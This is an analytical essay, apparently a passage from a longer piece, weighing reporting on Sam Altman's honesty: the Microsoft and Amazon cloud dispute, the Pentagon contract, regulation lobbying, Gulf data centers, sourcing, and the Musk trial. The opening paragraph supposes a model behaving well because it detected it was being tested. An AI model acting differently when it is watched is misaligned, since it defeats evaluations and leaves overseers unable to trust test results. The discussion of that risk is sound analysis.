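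Other questions are much harder, such as whether the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. If it did, another 10,000 clean runs would prove very little. Someone would have to examine the model's reasoning and internal workings, and for that Altman would have to rely on specialists he already has, including Saachi Jain and Zico Kolter. Chief executives of drug companies and airlines also depend on experts, and few people think they should all be chemists or pilots.

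Relying on specialists works less well when they disagree, as Leike and other executives did over the computing pledge. An executive who can follow the argument can ask each side what result would change its mind. Otherwise, he has to go by whom he trusts or whose attitude he likes. Altman's remark that his "vibes" don't match traditional AI safety sounds uncomfortably like a judgment of that kind.

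Remnick suggested that something in the research might have made Altman less alarmed, which would be a more flattering reason for his change of attitude. "He might, but he didn't," Marantz replied, meaning that Altman never made that argument to them.

Altman has also argued that a company needs a human at the top whom people can hold responsible. "They don't really want an AI CEO," he said on a podcast, reversing the view he had taken eight months earlier, The Next Web reported. A chief executive can take responsibility for a decision that specialists explained to him, so long as they feel free to tell him bad news and he passes it on accurately. Murati's account of her one-on-one meetings with Altman casts doubt on whether specialists felt free to tell him bad news, and the disputed safety approvals cast doubt on whether he passed it on accurately.

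## Conflicting statements to partners, officials and lawmakers

Mira Murati complained that Altman told different colleagues opposite things. Farrow thinks Altman treats people outside the company much the same way. When David Remnick asked what Altman wants, Farrow told WNYC Studios that he "very often wants what you want in this moment." Farrow believes Altman works out what the other person needs and then presents it as his own wish. Farrow paraphrased Altman's reply as saying that people evolve and that he has had to adapt to changing circumstances. Farrow considers this partly fair.

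The dates of the statements help to test that reply. Someone who changes his mind says one thing and later another, usually to everybody. To deceive two audiences, he has to keep them from comparing what he told them until at least one has acted on it. A negotiator may also ask for more than he expects to get, but this doesn't mislead anyone who knows he is negotiating.

### Microsoft and Amazon

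On February 27, 2026, OpenAI made two announcements about who could sell its technology. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) said the terms of their partnership had not changed. In the other, OpenAI (2026) said Amazon would invest $50 billion and offer OpenAI's models on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a competitor of Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

| Joint statement with Microsoft | Announcement with Amazon |
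|---|---|
| Azure is the only cloud that provides "stateless" access to OpenAI's models | AWS will offer a "stateful" service that OpenAI's models power |
| Azure will continue to host Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents | AWS will be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier |

A stateless connection keeps nothing between requests. If an insurance company uses a model to process a claim, its software has to send the relevant documents again with every question. A stateful service keeps the documents, records which steps it has finished and can wait two days for a manager's approval before it continues. The newsletter article *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that the distinction also has a legal purpose, because Microsoft's exclusive right covers only the stateless kind.

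Microsoft objected that a stateful service still has to run a model at every step. According to Farrow, its executives said that the Amazon product depended on something Microsoft was supposed to control, and that OpenAI could not deliver what it had announced. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights* reports that the plan was to run the models entirely on Amazon's infrastructure. But OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that Azure would host any stateless requests arising from the Amazon project, so the two arrangements were compatible only if Amazon's service never made such a request.

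By March 18 Microsoft was considering a lawsuit, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarized in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026). Executives thought the plan would violate "the spirit, if not the letter" of the contract. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it." In these remarks, neither the executives nor this person claimed that OpenAI had already broken the contract.

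It is hard to argue that OpenAI deceived Microsoft, which issued the joint statement with OpenAI and said in it that it was "excited to see" what OpenAI and Amazon would build. Microsoft also accepted the word "stateless," although the previous October Microsoft (2025) had described its exclusive right as covering "API products" (products that give other software access to the models) without that qualification. Either the contract already contained the narrower term, or Microsoft let OpenAI publicly narrow the right on the day of the Amazon deal. Microsoft would have a stronger complaint if it learned only later how Amazon's service would work.

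Scott Bickley, an analyst quoted in Network World's *OpenAI's $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, called the contract "quite convoluted" and thought its lack of clarity was "likely by design." Companies often leave a difficult point vague so they can sign a deal, then argue about it when money depends on the answer.

OpenAI and Microsoft reached a settlement on April 27. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud company, although they would normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through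 2030, up to a cap. On April 28, Amazon announced that it would sell OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) thought that by settling, Microsoft approved what was already happening.

Microsoft had strong reasons to settle. It owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at $135 billion, and OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A lawsuit that blocked Amazon's investment in OpenAI would have damaged Microsoft's own. OpenAI could count on Microsoft's wish to settle when it announced a product two months before getting clear permission. This was aggressive bargaining, and OpenAI paid for the permission.

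Some Microsoft executives have a lower opinion of Altman than this dispute would justify. At least one told The New Yorker that he had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements," according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*. The Amazon deal is much better evidence of renegotiating, which is ordinary business, than of misrepresenting, which is dishonest. One executive saw a "small but real chance" that people will eventually remember Altman as a scammer on the level of Bernie Madoff. Madoff sent his clients false account statements, whereas OpenAI published both of its announcements on its website on the same day.

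Outsiders had less protection than Microsoft. Customers and investors who read the Amazon announcement could easily have assumed that OpenAI had a clear right to do everything it described. Gizmodo mentions an earlier $100 billion deal with Nvidia that did not happen as the companies first announced it.

### The Pentagon contract

OpenAI announced the Amazon deal on the same day as its contract with the US Defense Department. OpenAI lacked the security accreditation for the classified systems that used Anthropic's Claude, but Amazon's cloud was already a key part of the Pentagon's infrastructure, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, which cites the New Yorker article. Microsoft had little basis to object to OpenAI serving the Pentagon through Amazon's cloud, because its October agreement let OpenAI serve national security customers on any cloud.

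Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose targets without a human. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes." Much of the sequence below comes from *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times article by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes based on interviews with a dozen people.

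- Tuesday, February 24: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to compromise.
- Wednesday, February 25: Altman discussed a contract for OpenAI with Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic. They had a rough framework within a day.
- Thursday, February 26: Altman told his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and that this was "an issue for the whole industry," according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).
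- Friday, February 27: At 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. At 5:14 Hegseth declared the company a security risk. Altman was finalizing OpenAI's contract with Michael at 10 p.m. and then announced it.
- Monday, March 2: After a backlash, OpenAI announced stricter terms. Altman wrote that the original deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy," as Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported.

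Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman stood with Anthropic publicly while "privately" negotiating for the same contract. That is only partly right, because Altman also told his staff in the memo about red lines that OpenAI was "going to see if there is a deal" and had held meetings about it. Axios had the memo by Friday, when *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026) reported his support for Anthropic's limits. Anyone following the news could have known that he wanted a contract. But Altman wrote as though the outcome were open, when he and Michael probably already had a framework. Michael recalled, "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump."

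The larger problem was that Altman defined the same red lines partly by what was lawful. His memo proposed a contract covering every use except those that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments," such as domestic surveillance. Anthropic objected that the law allows too much. For example, the Pentagon could buy phone location records from a data broker and have a model work out which Americans attended a protest. The purchase may well be legal, so a ban on unlawful surveillance might not prevent this. Anthropic wanted a binding promise on this kind of data, and Frenkel and colleagues report that the two sides still disagreed over a few words about surveillance when the talks ended.

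OpenAI's first contract had no such promise. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, said that weekend, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Two days later, the company and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data (OpenAI, 2026, *Our agreement with the Department of War*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new wording "a significant improvement," Nolan reported. The Pentagon could still argue that it had tracked someone unintentionally.

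Bullock added that the new wording did not address weapons. The contract stops OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and he had pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the policies as they exist today. It also said that its models would run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. This may be true of a drone that loses its connection, but it is less reassuring for one that stays connected. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the extra restrictions "window dressing."

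Tech Policy Press asked why the administration would accept from OpenAI the limits it had refused Anthropic. This was partly because the limits were different. In *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), a source told Axios that the restrictions reflected existing law and policy and that nobody had intended to create new legal standards. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Michael also preferred Altman to Amodei, whom he had publicly called a liar.

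Altman defended his haste as an attempt to "de-escalate" a fight that could hurt the whole industry. He asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and he called the blacklisting of Anthropic "a very bad decision." Pentagon officials can't have wanted to hear that, which counts against the theory that he tells every audience what it wants to hear. But he had also made the blacklisting easier, because the Pentagon could let Anthropic's deadline pass when Michael already had a replacement. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the companies had let the administration "play them off against one another." The rivalry benefited the government as the buyer, the reverse of the countries plan.

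Altman's general defense, that circumstances change, is weakest in the Pentagon case. The two announcements about Microsoft and Amazon were even closer together, but Microsoft knew about both. In the Pentagon case, Altman declared his support for Anthropic's limits after he had begun negotiating to replace the company. The biggest change that week, the blacklisting, came after he and Michael had drafted their framework. Even if he lied to no one, this could have misled his employees, many of whom had signed a letter supporting Anthropic and could reasonably have thought that "the same red lines" meant the same protections.

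His tone toward those employees also changed. On Friday afternoon, before he signed the contract, he told them that if a model refused a task, the government would not make OpenAI force it to comply, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* reports that on the following Tuesday he told them that they might think "the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad," but "You don't get to weigh in on that." The two positions are compatible, since a company can refuse some kinds of work without approving each military operation, but employees heard about the limits of their company's control only after Altman had signed. Hvylya reports that at least two senior people left, one of them for Anthropic.

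The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week raised more doubts about the contract. OpenAI has published parts of the contract but says government rules prevent it from publishing the rest. Bullock wrote on X that nobody could judge how strong the limits were without seeing the full contract.

### Asking for regulation and lobbying against it

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to regulate his industry. He proposed a new agency to license the development of large-scale models, according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he also wanted developers to test their models before release and hoped for global coordination, with the United States going first.

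About a month later, Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed in TIME that the company had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The evidence included a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022, which said, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) explains that Google and Microsoft had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for risky purposes, such as hiring or policing, rather than on those that build general-purpose models.

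A high-risk label would have required OpenAI to meet rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The lobbying seems to have worked. The text the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 included several changes OpenAI had proposed, according to a TIME article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation*.

This looks like the clearest example of Altman saying one thing in public and another in private, but the dates weaken it. OpenAI sent its paper eight months before he testified, and in between ChatGPT came out and changed what most people thought language models could do. OpenAI told TIME, in a reply quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act*, that European policymakers had asked for its comments and that the law had "evolved substantially" since then.

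The two positions are also compatible. GPT-3 was much weaker than the systems that worried Altman in 2023, and someone can want licenses for the most powerful models without wanting strict rules for all of them. His defense that he adapted to changing circumstances fits this case best, because the technology had changed and OpenAI gave that explanation at the time.

A European Commission official told TIME that OpenAI worried about overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like," International Business Times reported. Altman gave the senators a fairly specific plan, which Congress showed little urgency to pass, while OpenAI asked for exemptions from a law that Europe was already writing. Quartz called his testimony a "smart maneuver," since a company that expects regulation can help shape it by welcoming it. A licensing system can also protect established companies,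 which can afford the paperwork more easily than start-ups can.

Altman's later move away from regulation is harder to explain by changes in the technology. Biden administration officials told Farrow and Marantz that he often visited the White House and urged them to go further than the president's executive order on AI. He had donated to Democrats and compared Trump to Hitler. In 2024 he began saying the country would be fine whatever happened in the election, and after Trump took office he joined the new administration in promoting huge data centers. Trump officials such as Vice President JD Vance treated safety as a distraction.

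Altman had adapted mainly to a change in who held power. That is a good reason for a chief executive to change his lobbying strategy, but not to think that advanced AI needs less supervision than he had told Biden's officials. More capable models would seem to need more. Marantz thinks Altman was either "lying then" or is "lying now." Altman may have been sincere both times, but if so, his opinions changed with the election, when it was convenient for him.

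Farrow now calls Altman the "no regulation guy" and admits that Altman would dispute this. Altman has some grounds for disputing it. Kahn reported that Altman, while defending the Pentagon contract, wrote that it might be better if building AGI "were a government project" and that he was terrified of AI companies acting as though they had more power than the government. Months later, OpenAI called for international agreement on when AI development should slow down or stop. An opponent of all regulation would be unlikely to say these things, although neither is a call for a particular law that would bind OpenAI soon.

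### Data centers in the Gulf

OpenAI's founders cared a great deal about who would control AGI, and the company's 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power." Altman had appealed to a similar fear in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project as part of a pitch. According to Gizmodo, he provided no evidence when they asked for it. He may have believed a rumor, but the officials were deciding whether to spend billions and needed to know that the claim was only a rumor.

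OpenAI is now building a data center in the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy. Marantz told WNYC Studios that it would cover seven times the area of Central Park and need roughly as much electricity as Miami. Some people in the industry and in national security worry that such projects will give autocratic governments power over AI that the United States can't take back. Farrow described their worst case as a dictator with a disproportionate share of the most powerful technology on Earth. Altman has called computing power the new currency of the world, which makes it hard for him to argue that the location of computer chips is unimportant.

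Critics object separately to OpenAI taking Gulf money and to its putting data centers in the Gulf. Gulf investors who buy shares in OpenAI don't get control of it, because the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors. A government that hosts a data center has more direct power, since it could cut off the electricity, seize the chips or try to copy the models stored there. When Remnick observed that Hollywood takes Gulf money too, Marantz replied that where a film gets its funding is different from where you put "a country of geniuses in a data center," a phrase some people use for superintelligence.

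The defense that Altman was adapting to circumstances is fairly convincing when applied to his fundraising. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was more than 100 times as large as its founders' original commitment. Few investors can provide money on that scale, and Farrow acknowledged that raising money in the Middle East has become standard in Silicon Valley. He heard more grumbling about Altman than about others because Altman wanted so much money and promised so much infrastructure in return, especially in the Emirates.

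Higher costs are a weaker defense of the location, because they explain why OpenAI needs rich partners but don't make it safer to put advanced AI under an autocrat's control. A better argument for the Gulf projects, which Leopold Aschenbrenner described in 2024, is that these countries would otherwise turn to China. If so, American companies can at least set some conditions by building there themselves. But this argument would justify almost any project in the region, so its supporters need evidence that China could supply the same chips.

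None of this shows that Altman deceived anyone about the Gulf. OpenAI announced its Emirates project publicly, and the people who object to it know roughly what he is building. He seems to have decided that the need for computing power outweighs a danger he used to emphasize. That danger would be greater if OpenAI kept a copy of its most capable unreleased model there, which would be worth stealing, than if it only used the chips to answer ordinary ChatGPT questions for local customers.

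## How the reporters worked and how strong their evidence is

Farrow and Marantz worked on the article for about eighteen months and talked to well over 100 people. Farrow told The Verge that toward the end they considered printing the actual number, wondered whether that would look petty, and decided to "play it cool." They also had more than a dozen conversations with Altman. Farrow corrected Remnick when he said in the WNYC Studios interview that there had been six.

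Altman's cooperation changed what the magazine printed. Farrow spent many hours on the phone with him as the article was closing, and left some material out when Altman convinced him that it would be sensational even if it was true. The incidents that remain are a little more credible because Altman had a chance to argue against including them. But readers can't tell how often he had a good answer, and knowing that would help them judge whether the incidents form a pattern.

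Farrow told readers online that the first closing meeting lasted nearly eight hours and that the participants deliberated over every sentence, which is reassuring. He also hinted that he knew more about one subject than the article said. That hint deserves no weight, and it is unfair to Altman because he can't reply to unpublished evidence.

Farrow said people were very wary of going on the record at the start, but by the end board members were openly calling Altman a pathological liar. Perhaps they had stopped being afraid of him. It may also have become fashionable to criticize him, because OpenAI had stronger competitors by 2026 than in 2024. On *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic’s Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026), the reporters said they had interviewed Altman's friends, his enemies and some people who had been both.

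### What was already public

Much of the story had already appeared in books by Keach Hagey and Karen Hao, both of whom Farrow praised to The Verge. On *Hard Fork*, he and Marantz said they had added the full contents of Sutskever's memos, Amodei's notes, and more people speaking on the record. They also said they had found that Altman's ties to Gulf royals were closer than outsiders had realized and that WilmerHale's review produced no written report.

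The documents are the most valuable of these additions because a note from 2019 or a message from 2023 can show that a witness was already giving the same account before any journalist asked.

Marantz also said the article settled whether Altman left Y Combinator voluntarily, since the reporting suggested that he hadn't. That claim is too strong, because Paul Graham still denies firing him.

### Documents, witnesses and hearsay

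Klonick and colleagues describe the article as a narrative "with receipts." Some of the receipts are much better than others.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Document from the time | OpenAI's June 2019 memo on Microsoft's veto over mergers, which became a court exhibit | The veto existed, whatever Altman said about it |
| Named witness | Helen Toner on the safety approvals for GPT-4 | A director says that Altman misinformed the board, and others can question her |
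| Anonymous witness | The person who called Altman's assurance about the WilmerHale briefings "simply a lie" | Someone the reporters consider well informed contradicts him |
| Hearsay | Aaron Swartz's warning about Altman, as friends remembered it | Altman had a bad reputation with at least one person who knew him |

Documents are not always stronger evidence than testimony. Amodei's notes prove what he wrote down, which may differ from what happened, and Sutskever's memo contains much hearsay. Toner's account is stronger than most testimony because, according to IBTimes UK, she asked to see the paperwork on the approvals.

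Naming a source adds little if the source offers only an opinion. Sue Yoon, a former board member, spoke on the record about Altman's "fecklessness" and his ability to believe his own changing sales pitches, but nobody can check her opinion as they could check a date or a contract. An anonymous claim can be more useful if other people can check it. Several directors know whether anyone briefed them on WilmerHale's findings, for example, and any of them could correct the anonymous source if the claim is wrong.

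The finding that WilmerHale wrote no report is among the best supported in the article, because OpenAI's side has effectively confirmed it. On *Hard Fork*, the reporters said that one of the two directors who oversaw the review now maintains that a written report "was not needed."

The magazine's use of anonymous sources is easiest to defend where they describe events, because the reporters and their editors presumably know who these people are and could compare their accounts with documents. The sources also have reasons to stay anonymous. Altman estimates that he has invested in about 400 companies, so a critic who works in technology may well need money or a job from someone close to him. But Farrow himself told The Verge that many of these people are rich or powerful and risk very little by talking, and he blamed their silence on "cowardice." If he is right, more of them could have given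 their names.

Anonymous insults are harder to justify. Katie Couric Media reports that several sources called Altman a "sociopath" without prompting, and an unnamed board member accused him of an "almost sociopathic" lack of concern for people he deceives. Neither remark describes anything he did, though both show how angry some of his colleagues are. Readers who already distrust Altman will probably remember these remarks better than the contract terms.

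Errors by other outlets made the article's sourcing look worse than it was. IBTimes UK credited one quotation to "Daniel Kokotajlo Wainwright," apparently combining the names of Daniel Kokotajlo and Carroll Wainwright, both former OpenAI researchers. The Verge's interviewer quoted a Microsoft executive as contrasting Altman with Steve Jobs, and Farrow corrected him, saying that Jobs wasn't part of the quotation.

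### How to read "does not recall"

Altman disputes some of the events in the article and says he does not recall others. When he disputes an event, he usually gives his own version, which readers can compare with the other account. For example, he said he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior." When he says he doesn't recall an event, he neither confirms nor contradicts the other person's account.

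Altman may have answered this way because he had forgotten, or because he remembered and preferred not to say so. He may also have thought an event never happened but been reluctant to deny it flatly, because Musk's lawsuit was about to go to trial and a document could prove him wrong.

Altman's answer "I don't recall" is weak evidence against him. Suppose he would give it in response to four out of ten true stories and two out of ten false ones. A reader who thought a story had an even chance of being true should then raise that to two in three. If he would give it equally often in both cases, the reader's estimate should not change. Nobody knows the real figures, but it would be a mistake to treat the answer as a confession or a denial.

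Failing to remember an event is more suspicious when the event was memorable. Almost anyone could forget what they said about a livestream, but it is harder to forget a colleague reading a contract aloud to prove you wrong about it, although Altman was asked about this six years later. The same standard applies to his critics. Sutskever could not remember under oath what he and Altman had said about removing Toner from the board, and that doesn't show that he was hiding something.

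The magazine gave a vivid account of the Microsoft conversation, then added in parentheses that Altman said he did not remember it. Parentheses are a normal way to print a short reply, but they make it easy to skip.

### Rivals and their rumours

Altman's competitors have spread lurid stories about his private life. Farrow told Remnick that he received nearly a dozen calls about them from government officials, investment firms and rivals, and that he heard prominent executives repeat them at conferences as something everybody knew. Some of the material came in dossiers from Musk's intermediaries, several of whom Musk was paying. Musk declined an interview, but some of his intermediaries responded to the fact-checkers.

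The reporters investigated the stories for months, found no evidence for them, and said so in the article. Farrow later told Remnick that they had found "absolutely nothing" and that the central claim appeared to be untrue. He told The Verge only that he "did not find corroboration," which is more careful, because a reporter can rarely prove that something never happened. The article separately covers an accusation by a member of Altman's family, which Altman denies. Farrow acknowledged the limits of what outsiders can verify about it, according to Katie Couric Media.

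On *Hard Fork*, the reporters said they had discussed for months how to handle the rumours, since even a denial would spread them to new readers. They were probably right to mention the rumours, because so many people in the industry already believed them that silence would have helped whoever was spreading them. Their handling of the rumours also makes the rest of the article more believable, because writers who only wanted to hurt Altman would have been tempted to hint that the rumours had some truth to them.

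Farrow thinks the rumours have protected Altman by distracting people from criticism backed by evidence. That seems plausible, because someone who learns that the worst stories about Altman are baseless may well assume the others are too.

Rivals also stood to gain from the better-supported criticism, and their bias was harder to filter out. In a Crooked Media interview transcribed by StationLM, Marantz said that people who leave an AI company tend to raise a billion dollars and start another, so nearly every former colleague is now a competitor. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all did this. The reporters therefore looked for people who had left the industry, and Marantz said that some of the notes they obtained came from former employees who don't work for any rival. These former employees may still hold grudges, but they don't stand to make money if OpenAI does badly.

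### Adding up small incidents

Marantz concedes that many of the incidents would not justify firing anyone on their own. He argues that they become serious when readers see them together, and that the article had to be long for this reason. He says that if the memos had contained one simple, devastating fact, someone would have leaked it years ago.

Important people throughout Silicon Valley repeated the rumours, but the reporters found nothing to support them. A majority of Farrow's sources said they could not rely on what Altman told them, but the rumours show that agreement among many people isn't enough. The sources need to have reached that view through their own dealings with him, not from one another.

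Some of Altman's critics clearly reached their views independently. Partners at Y Combinator complained about him in 2018, and Amodei was writing his notes by 2019, so neither could have got the idea from the board's 2023 announcement that Altman was not consistently candid. Toner had her own experience with the safety approvals. Murati's and Sutskever's complaints should count mostly as one, because Murati supplied nearly all of Sutskever's screenshots. This leaves perhaps four largely separate origins for the complaints up to 2023, rather than a hundred. That is still quite a lot, especially as they cover different years and involve people who did not always like each other.

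Complaints made after the firing are weaker evidence. By then everyone in the industry had heard the accusation, and copies of what people called "the Ilya memos" were circulating in Silicon Valley. An investor who had once blamed a confusing conversation with Altman on haste might now remember it as a lie. He could be right, but his memory would no longer be independent of the memos.

Another difficulty is that anyone who runs large organizations for long enough will leave some people feeling deceived. If an honest chief executive has ten important conversations every working day, and one in a thousand leaves the other person feeling misled, there will be 25 aggrieved people after ten years of 250 working days each. Two determined reporters could find most of them and write a long, accurate and very damaging article.

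We need a comparison with other executives. One of the *Hard Fork* hosts pointed out that nobody tells stories like these about Satya Nadella, Google's Sundar Pichai or Apple's Tim Cook. That is a fair point, but nobody is known to have spent eighteen months asking 100 people about those men's honesty. The best available comparison comes from the sources, many of whom have worked with several founders and expect founders to exaggerate. Farrow said they still found Altman extraordinary.

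The kind of incident also matters more than the number. An honest man could easily make a joke about ping-pong that his colleagues take seriously, so that story is almost no evidence of dishonesty, and 50 more like it would add very little. An honest chief executive should be much less likely to tell his directors that a safety board has approved something it has not. One well-documented case of that outweighs most of the smaller stories in the article.

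The reporters sometimes included weak material. The article recounts without comment that when Altman and Amodei first arranged to have dinner, in 2015, Altman texted that his Uber had crashed and he would be ten minutes late. When the *Hard Fork* hosts asked whether the crash had really happened, the reporters said they would leave the detail "non-editorialized." But in an article about Altman's honesty, printing his excuse for being late invites readers to conclude that he made it up, and the reporters offered no evidence that he did.

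Some readers also complained, less convincingly, that the reporters had unfairly used an obscure question about "existential safety" to trick OpenAI's representative into answering that it was not a thing. Marantz replied that the reporters had asked several times and in several ways because "safety" can also mean protecting users' privacy or stopping chatbots from using bad language.

### The journalists' own interests

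Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker, has an agreement with OpenAI covering the use of its material. Remnick disclosed this in the radio interview and said that many other publishers have made similar deals because they feared AI companies would otherwise take their work without paying. The agreement gave the magazine's owner a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but the magazine still published the article. A defender of Altman might worry more about the fear Remnick described, because writers have good reason to resent companies whose products can imitate their work, and that resentment could affect how they report on the people who run those companies.

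Farrow told The Verge that he belongs to the class of authors who sued Anthropic over its use of copyrighted books. If anything, this small interest should make him less inclined to do Amodei a favor.

The *Hard Fork* hosts who interviewed the reporters also had connections, which they regularly disclose. One works for The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, and the other's fiancé works at Anthropic. Marantz is also an old friend of one host, Kevin Roose. The hosts still asked some of the better critical questions. Roose asked why character mattered so much when a kind and honest person could release a disastrous model and a manipulative one could release a safe one. The reporters answered that OpenAI's own founders had thought it mattered who controlled AGI, but agreed that industry-wide rules mattered more.

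OpenAI acquired TBPN, a technology talk show, while the magazine was finishing its fact-checking. Marantz joked that he would tune in for the show's independent view of the article.

### Defenders, and Farrow's own opinion

The *Hard Fork* hosts disagreed about how consistent the sources were. One said that everyone who investigates Altman comes back with essentially the same story. The other said he knew thoughtful people who admired Altman, but that they mostly defended him in private while his critics spoke in public. If so, published accounts make opinion of Altman look more negative than it is.

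He then asked whether the reporters had found any enthusiastic supporters with no financial connection to Altman. The first answer was a joke about an 11-year-old who had used ChatGPT to get through sixth grade. The reporters added that the article includes genuine defenders, but they did not name an independent one. That doesn't prove there are none, because people who know Altman well have usually worked for him or taken his money, and his critics' grievances come from the same kind of close ties.

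Investors had mixed opinions of Altman. One who had given him the benefit of the doubt in 2023 told Farrow that nobody had since disciplined him enough to change his behavior. Another ranked him below several other leading figures as a person who should build AGI. Several people ranked Musk last.

Farrow thinks Altman is no villain and usually believes what he says, which is a milder view than that of many people Farrow interviewed. He considers the article "fair and even generous" to Altman, and thinks Altman can move between different versions of reality without much effort or self-doubt. If Farrow is right, many of Altman's false statements were not lies in the ordinary sense, since a liar knows his statement is untrue. Altman's failures of memory would also be more believable. His colleagues would still be unable to rely on what he told them.

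But Farrow formed this view partly through long personal conversations with Altman, some of them off the record. He told Remnick that he felt "somewhat connected" to Altman and sensed some sincerity when they discussed the rumours. Many of Farrow's sources had felt the same way about Altman at first, and later warned Farrow to be somewhat skeptical of what Altman said.

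## The same claims under oath in Musk v. OpenAI

Three weeks after the New Yorker article came out, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial in Oakland, California, and jurors heard several of the article's main figures testify under oath. People risk little by exaggerating to a magazine reporter, but witnesses who lie in court can go to prison for perjury, and the other side's lawyers get to question them.

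### What Musk had to prove

Musk gave OpenAI roughly $38 million in donations and office rent, far less than the $1 billion he first pledged, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His first claim was breach of charitable trust. Someone who accepts money for a particular charitable purpose may have a legal duty to use it for that purpose, and Musk said OpenAI's founders broke that duty by building a business. His second claim, unjust enrichment, was that Altman and Brockman got rich from something that should have belonged to the charity. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule for OpenAI without a trial, Law360 reported.

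Musk wanted the court to remove both men from their posts and undo the 2025 restructuring. He also sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit, not for himself, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Other reports put the figure at $150 billion.

Much of the case depended on what the founders had told one another. Quartz (2026) reported that Musk admitted knowing about early talks on a for-profit structure but said Altman had given him assurances at the time. Altman testified that none of the founders had promised Musk they would never create a for-profit subsidiary. These conflicting accounts made Altman's truthfulness important, and Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, built his closing argument on it. "If you cannot trust him, if you don't believe him, they cannot win," he told the jury.

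Molo was exaggerating. Musk had to prove his case, so a juror who believed neither man could still side with OpenAI. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, replied that "no document and no other witness" supported Musk, while every other important witness supported Altman. She may have been right about the alleged promise, but she was plainly wrong if she meant Altman's honesty in general, since four of his former colleagues had testified against it.

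Other arguments in the case had little to do with honesty. Altman said he could not have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth roughly that much. Molo answered that a bank robber who takes a million dollars can't defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind.

### The four main accusers

Sutskever testified in person on May 11. He confirmed that he had written the memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying," and that he had prepared it at the board's request. According to Reuters, he also said that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati "for a long time." Reuters did not report whether she had agreed. If they had discussed it for that long, she had some idea of what he might do with the screenshots she gave him. That makes it harder to believe that she only wanted Altman to behave better,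 and stranger that the directors misjudged how she would react to the firing.

Sutskever's 2025 deposition had already shown that he had seen less firsthand than his memo suggested. His most direct knowledge was of what Altman had told him about who would lead OpenAI's research.

Murati is a better witness because she took part in the conversations she described. The court played her recorded testimony on May 6. A lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid and honest by autumn 2023. She paused for a very long time and answered "Not always," according to a reporter quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026). She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another.

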